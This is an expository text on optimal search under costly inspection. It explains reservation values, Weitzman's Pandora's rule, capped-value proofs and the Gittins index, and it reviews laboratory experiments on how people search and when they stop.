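Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing* (2011), got round this by recording how people's provisional choices changed while they searched. Their subjects, students at New York University, chose among dollar amounts written as sums in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". Each list contained 10, 20 or 40 sums, each with either three or seven operations. The amounts came from a distribution with an average of about $4, in which high values were rare, and subjects saw a graph of it in the instructions. Anyone could work out which sum was the largest, but doing so took effort.

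In the ordinary version, 22 subjects made 657 choices with no time limit, and only the final choice counted. They missed the best option 38 per cent of the time. In the second version, with 76 subjects, the computer picked a random moment within two minutes and paid whatever sum the subject had selected at that moment. The subjects did not know the moment in advance, so they had an incentive to always keep the best sum found so far selected.

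The subjects mostly moved from lower amounts to higher ones, which is consistent with working out one sum at a time and keeping the best. They tended to stop once they had found a high enough amount. The researchers estimated a threshold for each kind of list, allowing for some random variation in each decision to stop or continue. In the second version, the estimated thresholds matched these decisions in about 86 per cent of cases with short sums and 78 per cent with long ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A rule of searching for a fixed time fitted poorly, because subjects who found a large amount early stopped quickly.

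The thresholds in this table are for subjects whose behaviour broadly fitted a threshold rule.

| Sums in the list | Operations per sum | Missed the best option (ordinary version) | Threshold (ordinary version) | Threshold (random-moment version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | $10.05 | $10.17 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | $11.73 | $11.22 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | $16.38 | $15.15 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | $8.41 | $6.34 |
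| 20 | 7 | 56% | $8.39 | $8.92 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | $10.39 | $10.07 |

Longer sums take more effort, and thresholds were lower for them, as the reservation-value equation predicts. This is evidence against a threshold that stays the same however much effort the search takes.

The thresholds also rose with the number of sums in the list, which the equation does not predict. The subjects had recall and knew the distribution, and the sums in the longer list were no easier, so the number of sums should not have mattered. For short sums in the ordinary version, the threshold rose from $10.05, which would be right if working out one sum cost about 32 cents, to $16.38, which would be right if it cost about 6 cents.

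Caplin and colleagues suggest that the subjects may have brought a habit from everyday life, where people often don't know what is on offer and looking further into a large selection helps them find out. The estimation method could also explain part of the rise. A subject who worked through every sum but made a mistake about the largest would count as having stopped early. The amount such a subject settled on would tend to be higher in a longer list, since the best of 10 sums averages about $12 and the best of 40 about $17.

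But calculation mistakes are unlikely to explain all of the results. Caplin and colleagues also fitted a model in which people look at every sum and misjudge its value. Even with very large errors, this model predicted that subjects in the random-moment version would miss the best of 40 long sums 44 per cent of the time, but they missed it 81 per cent of the time. It also predicted more switches to worse sums than the subjects made.

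In the random-moment version, the moment that counts is increasingly likely to have passed as the two minutes go on, so further effort is less likely to affect the subject's pay. An optimal searcher would therefore lower the threshold during the round. Caplin and colleagues found no sign that subjects did this. They conclude that subjects may have been using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, as Simon proposed, instead of working out the best rule for each one.

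### Searching too little

Many laboratory experiments give subjects a known distribution and a stated search cost, so researchers can calculate the best threshold and compare it with what subjects do. According to a review by Zwick, Rapoport and colleagues (2001), in *Consumer Search*, a consistent finding is that people search less than an agent who maximises expected earnings would. In one of the earliest experiments, Andrew Schotter and Yale Braunstein (1981) watched people search and also asked how much they would have to be paid to give up the chance to search. With unlimited options, this amount should equal the reservation value, so the question measures the threshold directly.

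Marcu and Noussair tested the theory with 177 students at the University of Arizona, who each completed 180 searches. In each search, the student was selling an imaginary item and received offers between 0 and 1,000, all equally likely. The first offer was free and each further one cost 10. Some students could see at most four offers per search and others at most ten. In some groups, students could not return to an offer they had rejected. In others, they had a 50 per cent chance at each stage of being able to return to the best earlier offer.

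In two-thirds of the searches, students could also buy recall for one offer by paying a fee of 10 or 40 to "freeze" it, which kept it available until the end. Some airlines sell a similar option on ticket prices. Freezing is most useful near the end. Suppose a student without recall has an offer of 600 and one more offer to come. Accepting gives 600, and rejecting gives 490 on average after the search cost. Freezing the 600 for a fee of 10 and then looking at the last offer gives 680 on average, or 660 after the fee and the search cost. With one offer to come and a fee of 10, the student should accept an offer above 800, freeze one between about 141 and 800, and reject anything lower.

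The results for students without recall were as follows.

| Maximum number of offers | Fee to freeze an offer | Average offers seen: optimal | Average offers seen: actual | Average earnings: optimal | Average earnings: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No freezing | 2.23 | 2.25 | 765 | 742 |
| 4 | 40 | 2.58 | 2.54 | 773 | 749 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.98 | 2.60 | 791 | 772 |
| 10 | No freezing | 3.92 | 3.52 | 850 | 820 |
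| 10 | 40 | 4.05 | 3.60 | 854 | 820 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.62 | 3.87 | 853 | 816 |

Students searched longer when more offers were available and when freezing was cheaper, as the theory predicts. They stopped too early mainly when up to ten offers were available or when freezing was cheap, and they froze fewer offers than they should have. These mistakes cost them 2 to 5 per cent of the optimal earnings. With four offers and no freezing, they saw the right number of offers on average but still earned 3 per cent less than they could have. The average search length can therefore look optimal even when people accept some offers they should reject and reject others they should accept.

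Marcu and Noussair then tried to explain the early stopping. One possible explanation was risk aversion, since stopping gives a certain amount and continuing is a gamble. Another, which the economist Carl Kogut had proposed in 1990, was that people count money they have already spent as part of the cost of continuing. If each inspection costs 0.02, someone who has made three and treats the next as costing 0.08, the total for all four, would stop at an offer of 0.6 instead of 0.8. Marcu and Noussair also considered regret at accepting an offer worse than one rejected earlier, but in their setting, reluctance to do this would make people search longer. Another possibility was that people plan as if fewer offers remained than really do, which a later section discusses.

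None of these explanations improved on the optimal model overall. The researchers compared the theories on first offers where their predictions differed. When freezing was impossible, the optimal model correctly predicted 68 per cent of these decisions with four offers and 57 per cent with ten, and risk aversion predicted the rest. The case against sunk costs is weaker. The sunk-cost theory did as well as the optimal model with ten offers and no freezing, and better with ten offers and a fee of 40, where it was right 45 per cent of the time against 37. The test of risk aversion also assumed a single, typical degree of risk aversion.

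Sonnemans (1998), in *Strategies of Search*, recorded what information people looked at while searching and then had them write down a strategy. Many seemed to focus on their total earnings instead of what another draw would add, and most stopped too early. Risk aversion could explain only part of the early stopping. A second experiment suggested that the way people learn was partly responsible. Marcu and Noussair describe one way this could happen. Someone who searches too long sees the good offer they passed up, but someone who stops too early never sees what would have come next. People therefore learn from experience to lower their standards more often than to raise them.

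Other results suggest that practice can help. In *Recall Searching with and without Recall*, Neugebauer, Di Cagno and colleagues (2014) found that subjects moved towards the optimal rule over time. Those with recall came to search less on average, and those without it more.

People can also search too much, so early stopping is not a general feature of how people search. Zwick and colleagues asked 97 business students in Hong Kong to try to get the best flat on a list. A visit showed only how a flat ranked against those already seen, and an earlier flat might no longer be available. Most subjects made too few visits when visits were free and too many when each visit had a cost. This result does not contradict the experiments with known distributions, because the task is closer to the secretary problem than to the standard search model and has a different optimal rule.

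### The effect of a default

In the standard model, an option the agent can no longer have should not affect when they stop searching. Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (2025), in *Choosing to search*, tested whether it does. Their online subjects chose among ten strings of 50 symbols. Each string was worth one unit of money per # sign, about 20 units on average. One group just chose from the ten strings. A second group could first take a default worth 14 units, or give it up for good and choose from the ten. In a third group, a random draw decided whether each subject got the 14 units or had to choose from the ten.

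Someone in the third group who has to choose is in the same position as someone in the first, but knows about the lost 14. Chadd and colleagues suppose that people enjoy doing better than the default and dislike doing worse. If each unit above the default brings an extra satisfaction of γ, then once someone has found something better than the default, the expected improvement from another inspection is (1 + γ)E[max(x − y, 0)]. This changes the threshold as much as dividing the search cost by 1 + γ. In the uniform example, with a cost of 0.08, a default below 0.6 and γ equal to 1, the threshold would rise from 0.6 to about 0.72.

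The evidence for this effect is mixed. Subjects in the third group found the best option 71.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68.8 per cent in the first group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they spent longer on each problem (31 seconds, compared with 24), and when they missed the best option, they tended to pick a better alternative than the first group did. Chadd and colleagues did not measure thresholds directly.

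The effect is clearer in the second group and does not depend on feelings about the default. An agent with a reservation value below 14 should take the default without inspecting anything, so the people who search should be those who find inspection easy. Subjects rejected the default in about 82 per cent of problems, and 55 of the 92 did so every time. These 55 found the best option 79.3 per cent of the time, significantly more often than the third group. They also took less time, at 27 seconds per problem, as one would expect of people with lower search costs.

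## Which option to inspect first

When options differ in their costs and payoff distributions, the agent needs an order of inspection as well as a stopping point. Weitzman showed that reservation values settle both. Each option i has its own reservation value zᵢ, which solves the same equation as before:

cᵢ = E[max(xᵢ − zᵢ, 0)]

*Pandora's rule* then has two parts:

- Selection: if the agent inspects another option, it should be the uninspected one with the highest reservation value.
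- Stopping: the agent should stop and take the best payoff found so far once that payoff exceeds the reservation value of every uninspected option.

The rule assumes that inspection is required and that the agent has recall.

The student has offers from schools A, B and C, and each visit costs 0.25. A's reservation value is 4. B is worth 3 with probability 1/2, so its reservation value z solves (3 − z)/2 = 0.25, which gives 2.5. C is worth 10 with probability 1/20, so its reservation value solves (10 − z)/20 = 0.25, which gives 5. C has the highest reservation value, so the student should visit it first despite its low expected value. If C is worth 10, the student stops. Otherwise C is worth at most 1.5, and the student visits A, and then B unless A is worth 5. This plan yields 2.70 on average after visit costs, compared with 2.56 without the offer from C.

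The agent inspects the options with the highest reservation values first, so its standard for stopping falls as the search goes on, unlike in a search among identical options. After visiting C, the student stops for anything above 4. After visiting A, the student stops for anything above 2.5.

An option's reservation value depends only on its own cost and distribution. An agent with twenty options therefore solves twenty separate equations instead of working through more than a million sets of options. As Beyhaghi and Cai note, the agent can also fix the whole order in advance, so only the stopping point depends on what the inspections reveal.

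### Alpha and omega

Weitzman illustrated the rule with a research department looking for a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop either or both of two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use at most one. Developing a technology reveals how much it would save. The comparison below leaves out Weitzman's development times and interest rate.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
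| Search cost | 15 | 20 |
| Expected payoff | 77.5 | 48 |
| Expected payoff minus search cost | 62.5 | 28 |
| Reservation value | 70 | 140 |

The department should start with omega because omega has the higher reservation value. Omega's reservation value satisfies 0.2 × (240 − z) = 20, which gives 140, while alpha's satisfies (100 − z)/2 = 15, which gives 70. Weitzman expected most economists or engineers to guess that alpha should come first, since it costs less to develop, saves more on average, has a better worst case and is less risky.

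If it does, it stops in the one case in five where omega saves 240. Otherwise it develops alpha, which nets 62.5 on average. The expected result is

−20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78

If the department starts with alpha, it should go on to omega even after finding a saving of 100, because a one in five chance of saving another 140 is worth 28 and costs 20. It therefore always develops both technologies, and the expected result is

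−15 − 20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 77.5 = 75

The department ends up using the same technology under either order. Starting with omega avoids the cost of trying alpha, which is 15, in a fifth of cases, for an average saving of 3. Starting with alpha never avoids the cost of trying omega, because omega is worth trying whatever alpha turns out to save.

The best option to inspect first may not be the most valuable one to have. The department should inspect omega first, but removing alpha would lower the expected result from 78 to 28, whereas removing omega would lower it only to 62.5. The department also ends up using alpha four times out of five.

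### How costs and payoffs affect the order

Each extra unit of search cost lowers an option's reservation value by 1 divided by the probability of a payoff above that value, so the drop is largest for long shots. It is 2 for alpha and 5 for omega. The searcher should still inspect omega first as long as its search cost is below 34. At 34, both options have a reservation value of 70, and the order makes no difference. At that cost, inspecting omega alone has an expected payoff of 14 after the search cost, compared with 62.5 for alpha alone.

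Payoffs below the reservation value don't affect the order. If alpha's worse outcome were 0 instead of 55, its reservation value would still be 70 and the department would follow the same plan, although the expected result would fall from 78 to 56. Weitzman explains that the agent could inspect an option at any time, and the only reason to do it now is the chance of a payoff high enough to end the search; a bad result doesn't end it, however bad.

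Spreading out the high payoffs raises the reservation value. If alpha paid 130 or 25, its expected payoff would still be 77.5, but its reservation value would be 100. The effect is easiest to see for an option that pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing. An agent who already has z gains R − z with probability p, so p(R − z) = c and

z = R − c/p = (pR − c)/p

The last expression is the expected payoff minus the search cost, divided by the probability of success. Among options that net the same amount on average, the agent should therefore start with the one least likely to succeed. Suppose two options cost 10 each, and one pays 40 with probability 1/2 while the other pays 200 with probability 1/10. Each nets 10 on average on its own, but their reservation values are 20 and 100. Starting with the riskier option nets 19 on average, and starting with the safer one nets 18. *Gittins Index,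 Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning* (Heckman, 2021) applies the formula to people trying out occupations or college majors, where it implies that they should try the riskier of two equally promising ones first.

If all the options offer the same R, the agent should start with the one that has the highest probability of success per unit of cost. Weitzman notes that this is also the well-known rule for finding a lost object. If lost keys have a 10 per cent chance of being in a drawer that takes one minute to search and a 50 per cent chance of being in a garage that takes ten, their owner should search the drawer first, because it offers twice the probability of success per minute.

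The reservation value also depends on how much an inspection reveals. The earlier option, which pays 0 or 100 with equal chance and costs 10 to inspect, has a reservation value of 80. If inspection is right only 70 per cent of the time, the option's expected value afterwards is either 70 or 30, and its reservation value falls to 50. *Attraction Via Prices and Information* (2024) applies this to firms competing for shoppers' visits. At a given price, letting visitors learn more about a firm's product never lowers the firm's reservation value, and may lead shoppers to visit it earlier.

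*Ordered Consumer Search* (Armstrong, 2016) lists the main influences on the order in which shoppers inspect products. Shoppers should look first at products that are riskier, lower-priced, easier to inspect or likely to be better. A shop can influence this order by putting some products at eye level.

### Delay

Inspections can take time, and a payoff is worth less the later the agent receives it. Let β be the present value of receiving 1 when the result of the inspection arrives. Weitzman's equation for the reservation value is then

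c = β E[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − β)z

The first term on the right is the expected improvement over z, discounted because it comes after a delay. The second is what the agent loses by waiting for z. Longer delays and higher interest rates lower the reservation value, and Pandora's rule is still optimal with the new values. For the option that pays 0 or 100, a β of 0.9 lowers the reservation value from 80 to about 64.

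Weitzman points out that 1 − β could instead be the probability that an inspection causes an accident, ending the search and destroying every payoff. This version covers an old puzzle about gold mining, in which a single machine can work several mines in any order. Mine i yields an amount of gold Gᵢ, after which the machine breaks down permanently with probability qᵢ. In the search model, each inspection has a negative cost, −Gᵢ, and a payoff of zero, so the equation gives z = Gᵢ/qᵢ. A mine with 30 units of gold and a 10 per cent risk of breakdown has a z of 300, so it should be worked before one with 50 units and a 25 per cent risk, which has a z of 200. That order yields 75 units on average, and the reverse order yields 72.5.

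### When the agent can inspect only some of the options

Pandora's rule can fail when the number of inspections is limited, as in the earlier case of a student who can make only one visit. A department that can develop only one technology should choose alpha, which nets 62.5, over omega, which nets 28. Omega goes first in the original problem partly because the department can turn to alpha if omega fails, which the limit prevents.

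If the agent can inspect only m of n options, Weitzman suggests choosing which m to consider and then applying Pandora's rule to those. Finding the right m options is laborious, and the agent can sometimes do better than any fixed list by using the first result to decide what to inspect next. Suppose the department can develop only two technologies and has a third option, gamma, which costs 1 to develop and is equally likely to save 100 or nothing. The best fixed pair is gamma and alpha, which nets 80.25 on average. The department can raise this average to 84.25 by starting with gamma, then developing omega if gamma saves 100 and alpha if it saves nothing.

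### Weitzman's proof

Weitzman used an exchange argument. He took a plan that breaks the rule, swapped the order of two inspections and showed that the new plan is better. The proof is by induction on the number of uninspected options. With one uninspected option, the rule follows from the definition of the reservation value. Suppose the rule is optimal whenever m uninspected options remain, and consider an agent with m + 1. Let j be the uninspected option with the highest reservation value, and y the best payoff so far.

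Working backwards gives the stopping part of the rule, as it did for identical options. The agent should stop if y is at least zⱼ and inspect an option if y is lower.

To show that the agent should start with j, Weitzman supposes that it starts with another option, k, whose reservation value is lower. After that, m options remain, so the agent does best to follow Pandora's rule and inspect j next, unless k's payoff is high enough to end the search. Weitzman compares this plan with one that inspects j first, stops if j's payoff is at least as high as every remaining reservation value, and otherwise inspects k and then follows the rule. He writes out the expected result of each plan, uses the reservation-value equation to substitute for the costs, and finds that the second plan is better, so starting with k cannot be optimal.

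The general algebra is long, so suppose j and k are the only options, the outside option is worth 0, each option pays either a fixed amount or nothing, and a success with either one ends the search. From the earlier formula, each option nets pz on its own. Starting with j yields pⱼzⱼ + (1 − pⱼ)pₖzₖ, and starting with k yields pₖzₖ + (1 − pₖ)pⱼzⱼ. The difference is pⱼpₖ(zⱼ − zₖ), which is positive because j has the higher reservation value.

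### A proof using capped values

Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016), in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, gave a shorter proof for the case without delays, which also shows how much the whole search is worth. It uses the *capped value*, the smaller of an option's payoff and its reservation value:

κᵢ = min(xᵢ, zᵢ)

Alpha's capped value is 55 or 70, with equal probability. Omega's is 140 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0.

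Singla (2022), in *Pandora's Box and Index Policies*, explains the idea as a deal with an investor. The investor pays for the inspection and in return keeps any part of the payoff above zᵢ. This part is the bonus, bᵢ = max(xᵢ − zᵢ, 0), so xᵢ = κᵢ + bᵢ. The agent searches for free but receives only the capped value κᵢ of the option it chooses. By the definition of the reservation value, the expected bonus equals the search cost, so the investor breaks even on average only if the agent always takes an option that turns out to have a bonus.

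The first half of the proof shows that no policy can earn more than the expected highest capped value. For any policy, let Iᵢ be 1 if the agent inspects option i and 0 if not, and let Aᵢ be 1 if the agent chooses it and 0 if not. Treat the outside option as one that the agent has already inspected for free, with a capped value of x₀ and no bonus. The expected result of the policy is

E[Σ Aᵢxᵢ − Σ Iᵢcᵢ]

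1. The agent decides whether to inspect option i before learning xᵢ, and the other payoffs reveal nothing about it. The expected bonus is therefore still cᵢ when the agent decides to inspect, which means that E[Iᵢcᵢ] = E[Iᵢbᵢ].
2. Replacing cᵢ with bᵢ and xᵢ with κᵢ + bᵢ turns the expected result into E[Σ Aᵢκᵢ − Σ (Iᵢ − Aᵢ)bᵢ]. The agent gets the capped value of the option it chooses and loses the bonus of every option that it inspects but doesn't choose.
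3. The agent must inspect an option before choosing it, so Iᵢ − Aᵢ is never negative. Bonuses are never negative either, so the expected result is at most E[Σ Aᵢκᵢ]. Since the agent chooses only one option, this is at most E[maxᵢ κᵢ].

The second half shows that an agent following Pandora's rule earns exactly this amount if the agent never loses a bonus and always chooses the option with the highest capped value.

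Suppose the agent inspects option i and finds a bonus, meaning that xᵢ is above zᵢ. Because the agent inspects options in descending order of reservation value, the remaining options have reservation values of at most zᵢ, so the agent stops. The payoffs found earlier are also at most zᵢ, because otherwise the agent would have stopped before inspecting i. Option i is therefore the best one found, so the agent chooses it and receives the bonus.

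No other option has a higher capped value than the chosen one. If the chosen option has no bonus, its capped value equals its payoff. The other inspected options have payoffs no higher than this, and because the agent stopped, the uninspected options have reservation values no higher than this. If the chosen option has a bonus, its capped value equals its reservation value, and the previous paragraph showed that no earlier payoff or remaining reservation value is higher.

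Beyhaghi and Cai check the formula on alpha and omega. The highest capped value is omega's 140 with probability 0.2, and otherwise it is alpha's, which averages 62.5. The expected highest capped value is 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78, as before. By the proof's reasoning, starting with alpha yields only 75 because, one time in ten, alpha turns out to save 100 and omega 240. The department then uses omega and loses alpha's bonus of 30, which reduces the expected result by 3.

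The formula makes it easy to calculate what a search is worth. In the earlier example, payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each inspection costs 0.02, so every option's capped value is the smaller of its payoff and 0.8. With n options, the expected highest capped value is 0.8 − 0.8ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). This is 0.629 for two options and 0.792 for ten, the same results as working backwards.

### Which option the agent ends up with

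An agent who follows Pandora's rule always ends up with the option that has the highest capped value. Armstrong gives an example with three options:

| Option | Reservation value | Payoff | Capped value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The agent inspects option 2 first and finds a payoff of 4. It then inspects option 1, whose reservation value is 5, finds a payoff of 2, and goes back to option 2. It never inspects option 3, which has the highest payoff. Someone who knew all the payoffs could predict the agent's choice from the last column, without following the search.

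According to Beyhaghi and Cai, Armstrong, as well as Choi, Dai and Kim (2016), discovered the link with capped values independently of Kleinberg and colleagues. *Shopping and Pricing on Online Marketplaces*, the paper by Choi, Dai and Kim, studies how many people buy from each seller. In its model, shoppers see every price, and part of what each product is worth to them, before visiting any seller. With two sellers, A and B, a shopper can buy from A in three ways. They can visit A and buy at once, visit A and come back after trying B, or visit B first and then buy from A. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of sellers. Capped values replace all these paths with a single comparison, in which the shopper buys from the seller with the highest capped value minus price, provided that difference beats the outside option.

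The comparison also shows that the effect of the hidden part of a product's worth on sales depends on the cost of a visit. A shopper who finds a payoff above the reservation value buys at once, no matter how far above it is. The hidden part has almost no effect on which product shoppers buy when visits are very costly, but it matters as much as what they know beforehand when visits are nearly free.

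In *Consumer Search and Price Competition* (2018), Choi and colleagues found that when sellers advertise their prices, lower search costs lead to higher prices. This contradicts most earlier models, in which shoppers learn prices only by visiting. High search costs make shoppers more likely to buy from the first seller they visit, so sellers cut their advertised prices to get that visit. In one of Armstrong's examples with two sellers and advertised prices, the price is about 0.31 when shoppers have search costs and 0.41 when they have none. Shoppers are still better off without search costs, because the lower price doesn't fully compensate them for the cost of searching.

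Kleinberg and colleagues used capped values to study auctions in which bidders must pay to find out what an item is worth to them. Press reports suggest that when a big technology company buys a start-up, investigating it typically costs 20 to 40 per cent of the size of the deal. The total benefit is greatest if the bidders investigate in descending order of reservation value and stop once one of them values the item highly enough.

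A Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody buys, encourages this order. A bidder has no reason to investigate until the price falls to their reservation value, and if the item turns out to be worth more than that, they can buy it immediately. In an auction with rising prices, a bidder may pay to investigate, find that the item is very valuable, and still lose it to someone else. In simulations based on start-up acquisitions and US timber auctions, badly coordinated investigation typically lost several per cent of the possible benefit under the standard formats.

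### The Gittins index

Pandora's rule is a special case of a result that John Gittins proved in the 1970s while working on the bandit problem. Scully and Terenin repeat a story in which one eminent researcher asks another what he would say if told that somebody had solved that problem, and the other replies that it isn't the sort that can be solved.

In Scully and Terenin's version of the theorem, an agent faces several independent processes and advances one of them at each step. Advancing a process brings a reward or a cost and changes its state at random, while the others stay as they are. The *Gittins index* of a process is the sure payoff at which the agent would be indifferent between taking that payoff now and advancing the process at least once more, with the payoff still available afterwards. By the theorem, a policy is optimal exactly when it always advances the process with the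 highest index.

In the search problem, each option is a process with three states: uninspected, inspected and chosen. Its index is its reservation value before inspection and its payoff afterwards. Advancing an inspected option means choosing it, so both parts of Pandora's rule follow from always advancing the option with the highest index. *Pandora's Problem with Combinatorial Cost* (2023) credits a 2003 paper by Ioana Dumitriu and colleagues with showing that the problem can take this form, with the Gittins index equal to the reservation value.

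An option's index is z before inspection and x afterwards, so its capped value is the lowest index it has had by the time the agent can choose it. Kleinberg and colleagues relate this value to the "prevailing charge", a quantity Weber (1992) used in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* to prove Gittins's theorem without an exchange argument.

The general theorem covers research that proceeds in stages, which Weitzman's model leaves out. Suppose the department can start omega with a pilot study that costs 5. With probability 0.6, the pilot shows that omega would save nothing. Otherwise, the department can pay another 15 to learn whether omega would save 240 or nothing, two outcomes that are now equally likely. The full cost is still 20 and the overall chance of success is still 0.2, but the department can now abandon omega after a bad pilot.

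This raises omega's initial index from 140 to 185. After a good pilot the index rises to 210, so the department continues with omega. After a bad one it turns to alpha. If omega succeeds, the lowest index it has had is 185, so the expected result is 0.2 × 185 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 87. This is 9 more than before, because the department avoids spending 15 in 60 per cent of cases. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a rule of this kind is optimal when the agent must complete every stage of an option before choosing it.

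The theorem doesn't cover some other changes to the problem. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (Olszewski and Weber, 2015) examines which payoffs keep a version of the rule optimal when agents benefit from every prize they uncover, as well as the one they finally take. The theorem also requires that inspecting one option leaves the others unchanged, so it doesn't apply when one option's payoff is informative about another's. And it allows only one way to advance each process, which excludes problems where the agent can either inspect an option or take it without inspection.

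## Judging each inspection as if it were the last

An agent who has never heard of reservation values might simply inspect whichever option looks most worthwhile at the moment. The *one-step rule* makes this precise. If y is the best payoff found so far, the one-step gain from inspecting option i is

E[max(xᵢ − y, 0)] − cᵢ

The agent inspects the option with the largest gain, recalculates the gains, and stops when none is positive. It calculates each gain as if that inspection were the last one before the final choice, ignoring any later inspections it might make.

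### Where the rule is right and where it goes wrong

With required inspection and recall, an option's one-step gain is positive exactly when y is below its reservation value. The one-step rule and Pandora's rule therefore agree on whether to stop, given the same remaining options and the same y. When the options are identical, the order of inspection doesn't matter, so the one-step rule is optimal.

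Looking one step ahead is enough here because y never falls. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, another chapter of Ferguson's textbook, covers the general case. A problem is monotone if, once the one-step rule calls for stopping, it will still call for stopping whatever the agent finds next. The one-step rule is optimal in every monotone problem with a limited number of stages, and under some extra conditions when the number of stages is unlimited.

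Without recall, the problem is no longer monotone. Suppose payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each inspection costs 0.02. An agent who treats the next option as the last accepts anything above 0.48, however many options remain. With ten options, this rule nets about 0.70 on average, while the optimal rule starts with a threshold of about 0.77 and nets 0.778. People who planned this way would stop too early, as many of Marcu and Noussair's students did. But short planning explained their decisions no better overall than the optimal model did.

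When options differ, the one-step rule can choose the wrong order even with recall. In Weitzman's research problem, it starts with alpha because alpha has the larger one-step gain. That comparison leaves out the department's option of turning to alpha if omega fails.

### Game A

In *Costly Information Acquisition*, Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006) tested which of the two rules people follow. They call the one-step rule "directed cognition" because they see it as directing attention to where it seems most useful. Their subjects, 129 Harvard undergraduates and summer school students, each played ten games in random order. Every game offered a sure $1 and two uncertain projects, each of which paid either a fixed prize or nothing. Subjects could pay $1 to find out whether a project was a winner, and they could take only the sure dollar or a project they knew to be a winner.

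In game A, one project paid $21 with probability 0.09 and the other paid $10 with probability 0.76.

| | $21 project | $10 project |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation value | 21 − 1/0.09 = 9.89 | 10 − 1/0.76 = 8.68 |
| One-step gain | 0.09 × (21 − 1) − 1 = 0.80 | 0.76 × (10 − 1) − 1 = 5.84 |

A subject following Pandora's rule inspects the long shot first, while one following the one-step rule inspects the $10 project first. Under either rule, the subject should stop after finding a winner.

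The two rules gave different first moves in five of the games, A to E. The last column of this table shows how much a subject loses on average by starting with the more likely project and playing optimally after that.

| Game | Long shot | Likelier project | First inspected the long shot (optimal) | First inspected the likelier project (one-step) | Average loss from the one-step order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
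| A | $21, probability 0.09 | $10, probability 0.76 | 33% | 65% | 8 cents |
| B | $19, probability 0.11 | $10, probability 0.79 | 35% | 63% | 10 cents |
| C | $23, probability 0.09 | $13, probability 0.72 | 42% | 57% | 2 cents |
| D | $18, probability 0.12 | $10, probability 0.81 | 28% | 70% | 9 cents |
| E | $20, probability 0.12 | $12, probability 0.85 | 34% | 62% | 9 cents |

On average, 34 per cent of first moves were optimal and 63 per cent followed the one-step rule. In the remaining cases, subjects took the sure dollar at once. Counting every move in a game, including the final choice, 22 per cent of subjects followed the one-step rule in all five games, 11 per cent followed the optimal rule in all five, and 47 per cent played none of the five optimally.

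### What the first moves show

The mistakes cost subjects very little. In game A, starting with the long shot yields $7.11 on average, and starting with the $10 project yields $7.03. Subjects had little reason to work out the better order and could hardly have discovered it from their winnings. But such small losses explain careless play better than they explain a consistent preference for the worse order. Subjects who didn't care about the order should have split about evenly, and these subjects chose the worse order almost twice as often as the better one.

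Dislike of risk is one possible reason, because starting with the likelier project makes winnings less variable. Gabaix and colleagues reply that standard estimates of risk aversion and loss aversion leave both rules' predictions unchanged. But the margin is small. Suppose a subject in game A scores each result by the square root of how far it is above the worst possible result, a net loss of $1. Starting with the $10 project then scores 2.50 and starting with the long shot scores 2.49, so a subject this averse to risk would choose the one-step order even after considering the whole search.

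People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight. This would make the long shots more attractive, so it cannot explain why most subjects avoided them. But it could hide a failure of the one-step rule in other games. A referee suggested a game with a $10 prize at probability 0.8 and a $70 prize at probability 0.1. The one-step gains are 6.2 and 5.9, so under the rule people should still start with the $10 project. Gabaix and colleagues accept that people might well start with the $70 one, suggest that overweighting the 0.1 could be the reason, and acknowledge that their own gambles may be special.

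In all ten games, the project with the larger one-step gain also has the higher expected payoff, so subjects may have chosen their first inspection by expected payoff alone. They were not simply choosing the project more likely to succeed. In games F to I, both the optimal rule and the one-step rule start with the project less likely to succeed, and so did between 67 and 74 per cent of subjects' first moves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that most people don't search in the optimal order, but weaker evidence that they calculate one-step gains.

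### Choosing among goods with many attributes

In the second experiment, 388 Harvard undergraduates chose among eight goods, each shown on a screen as a row of ten boxes, one for each attribute. Each box contained a positive or negative number of cents, and subjects earned the sum of the boxes in the row they chose. The numbers averaged zero and varied most in the first column and least in the last. Subjects could see the first column, but could read the other boxes only one at a time, by clicking on them. Some games had a fixed time limit of 10 to 49 seconds. For the others, subjects had 25 minutes in total to play as many as they liked, so time spent on one game left less for the rest.

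Opening one box often has almost no value on its own. Suppose row A is worth 1.5 on average and row B is worth 0, and A has two unopened boxes that each contain 1 or −1. One box can lower A only to 0.5, so opening it cannot change the choice. Both together can lower A to −0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Gabaix and colleagues therefore let a single "step" consist of opening several boxes in the same row. If a row's expected value differs from that of the best alternative by x, and the boxes would move it by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, then opening them is worth

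σφ(x/σ) − |x|Φ(−|x|/σ)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. In one of their examples, a row is 51 cents behind the leader. Opening its next box is worth about 1.7 cents, but opening the next three is worth 7.5 cents, or 2.5 cents per box. The model always takes the step with the highest value per box.

This model predicted some of the subjects' behaviour well. When subjects controlled their own time, the number of boxes they opened had a correlation of 0.66 with the model's prediction across 160 games. For rules that stop at the first row above a fixed standard, the correlation was about zero. The value of looking further was also the best predictor of when subjects moved on to the next game. When this value fell by one standard deviation, the chance of stopping more than doubled.

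Other predictions failed. With a fixed time limit, subjects opened two or three boxes even in the least promising rows, where the model predicts one at most. When subjects controlled their own time, Gabaix and colleagues valued that time at the subjects' expected earnings, or 0.49 cents per box. At this price the model predicts about 16 boxes per game, but subjects opened 26, and would have earned more by opening fewer and playing more games. Subjects also became more likely to stop as they opened more boxes, even when the value of looking further was the same.

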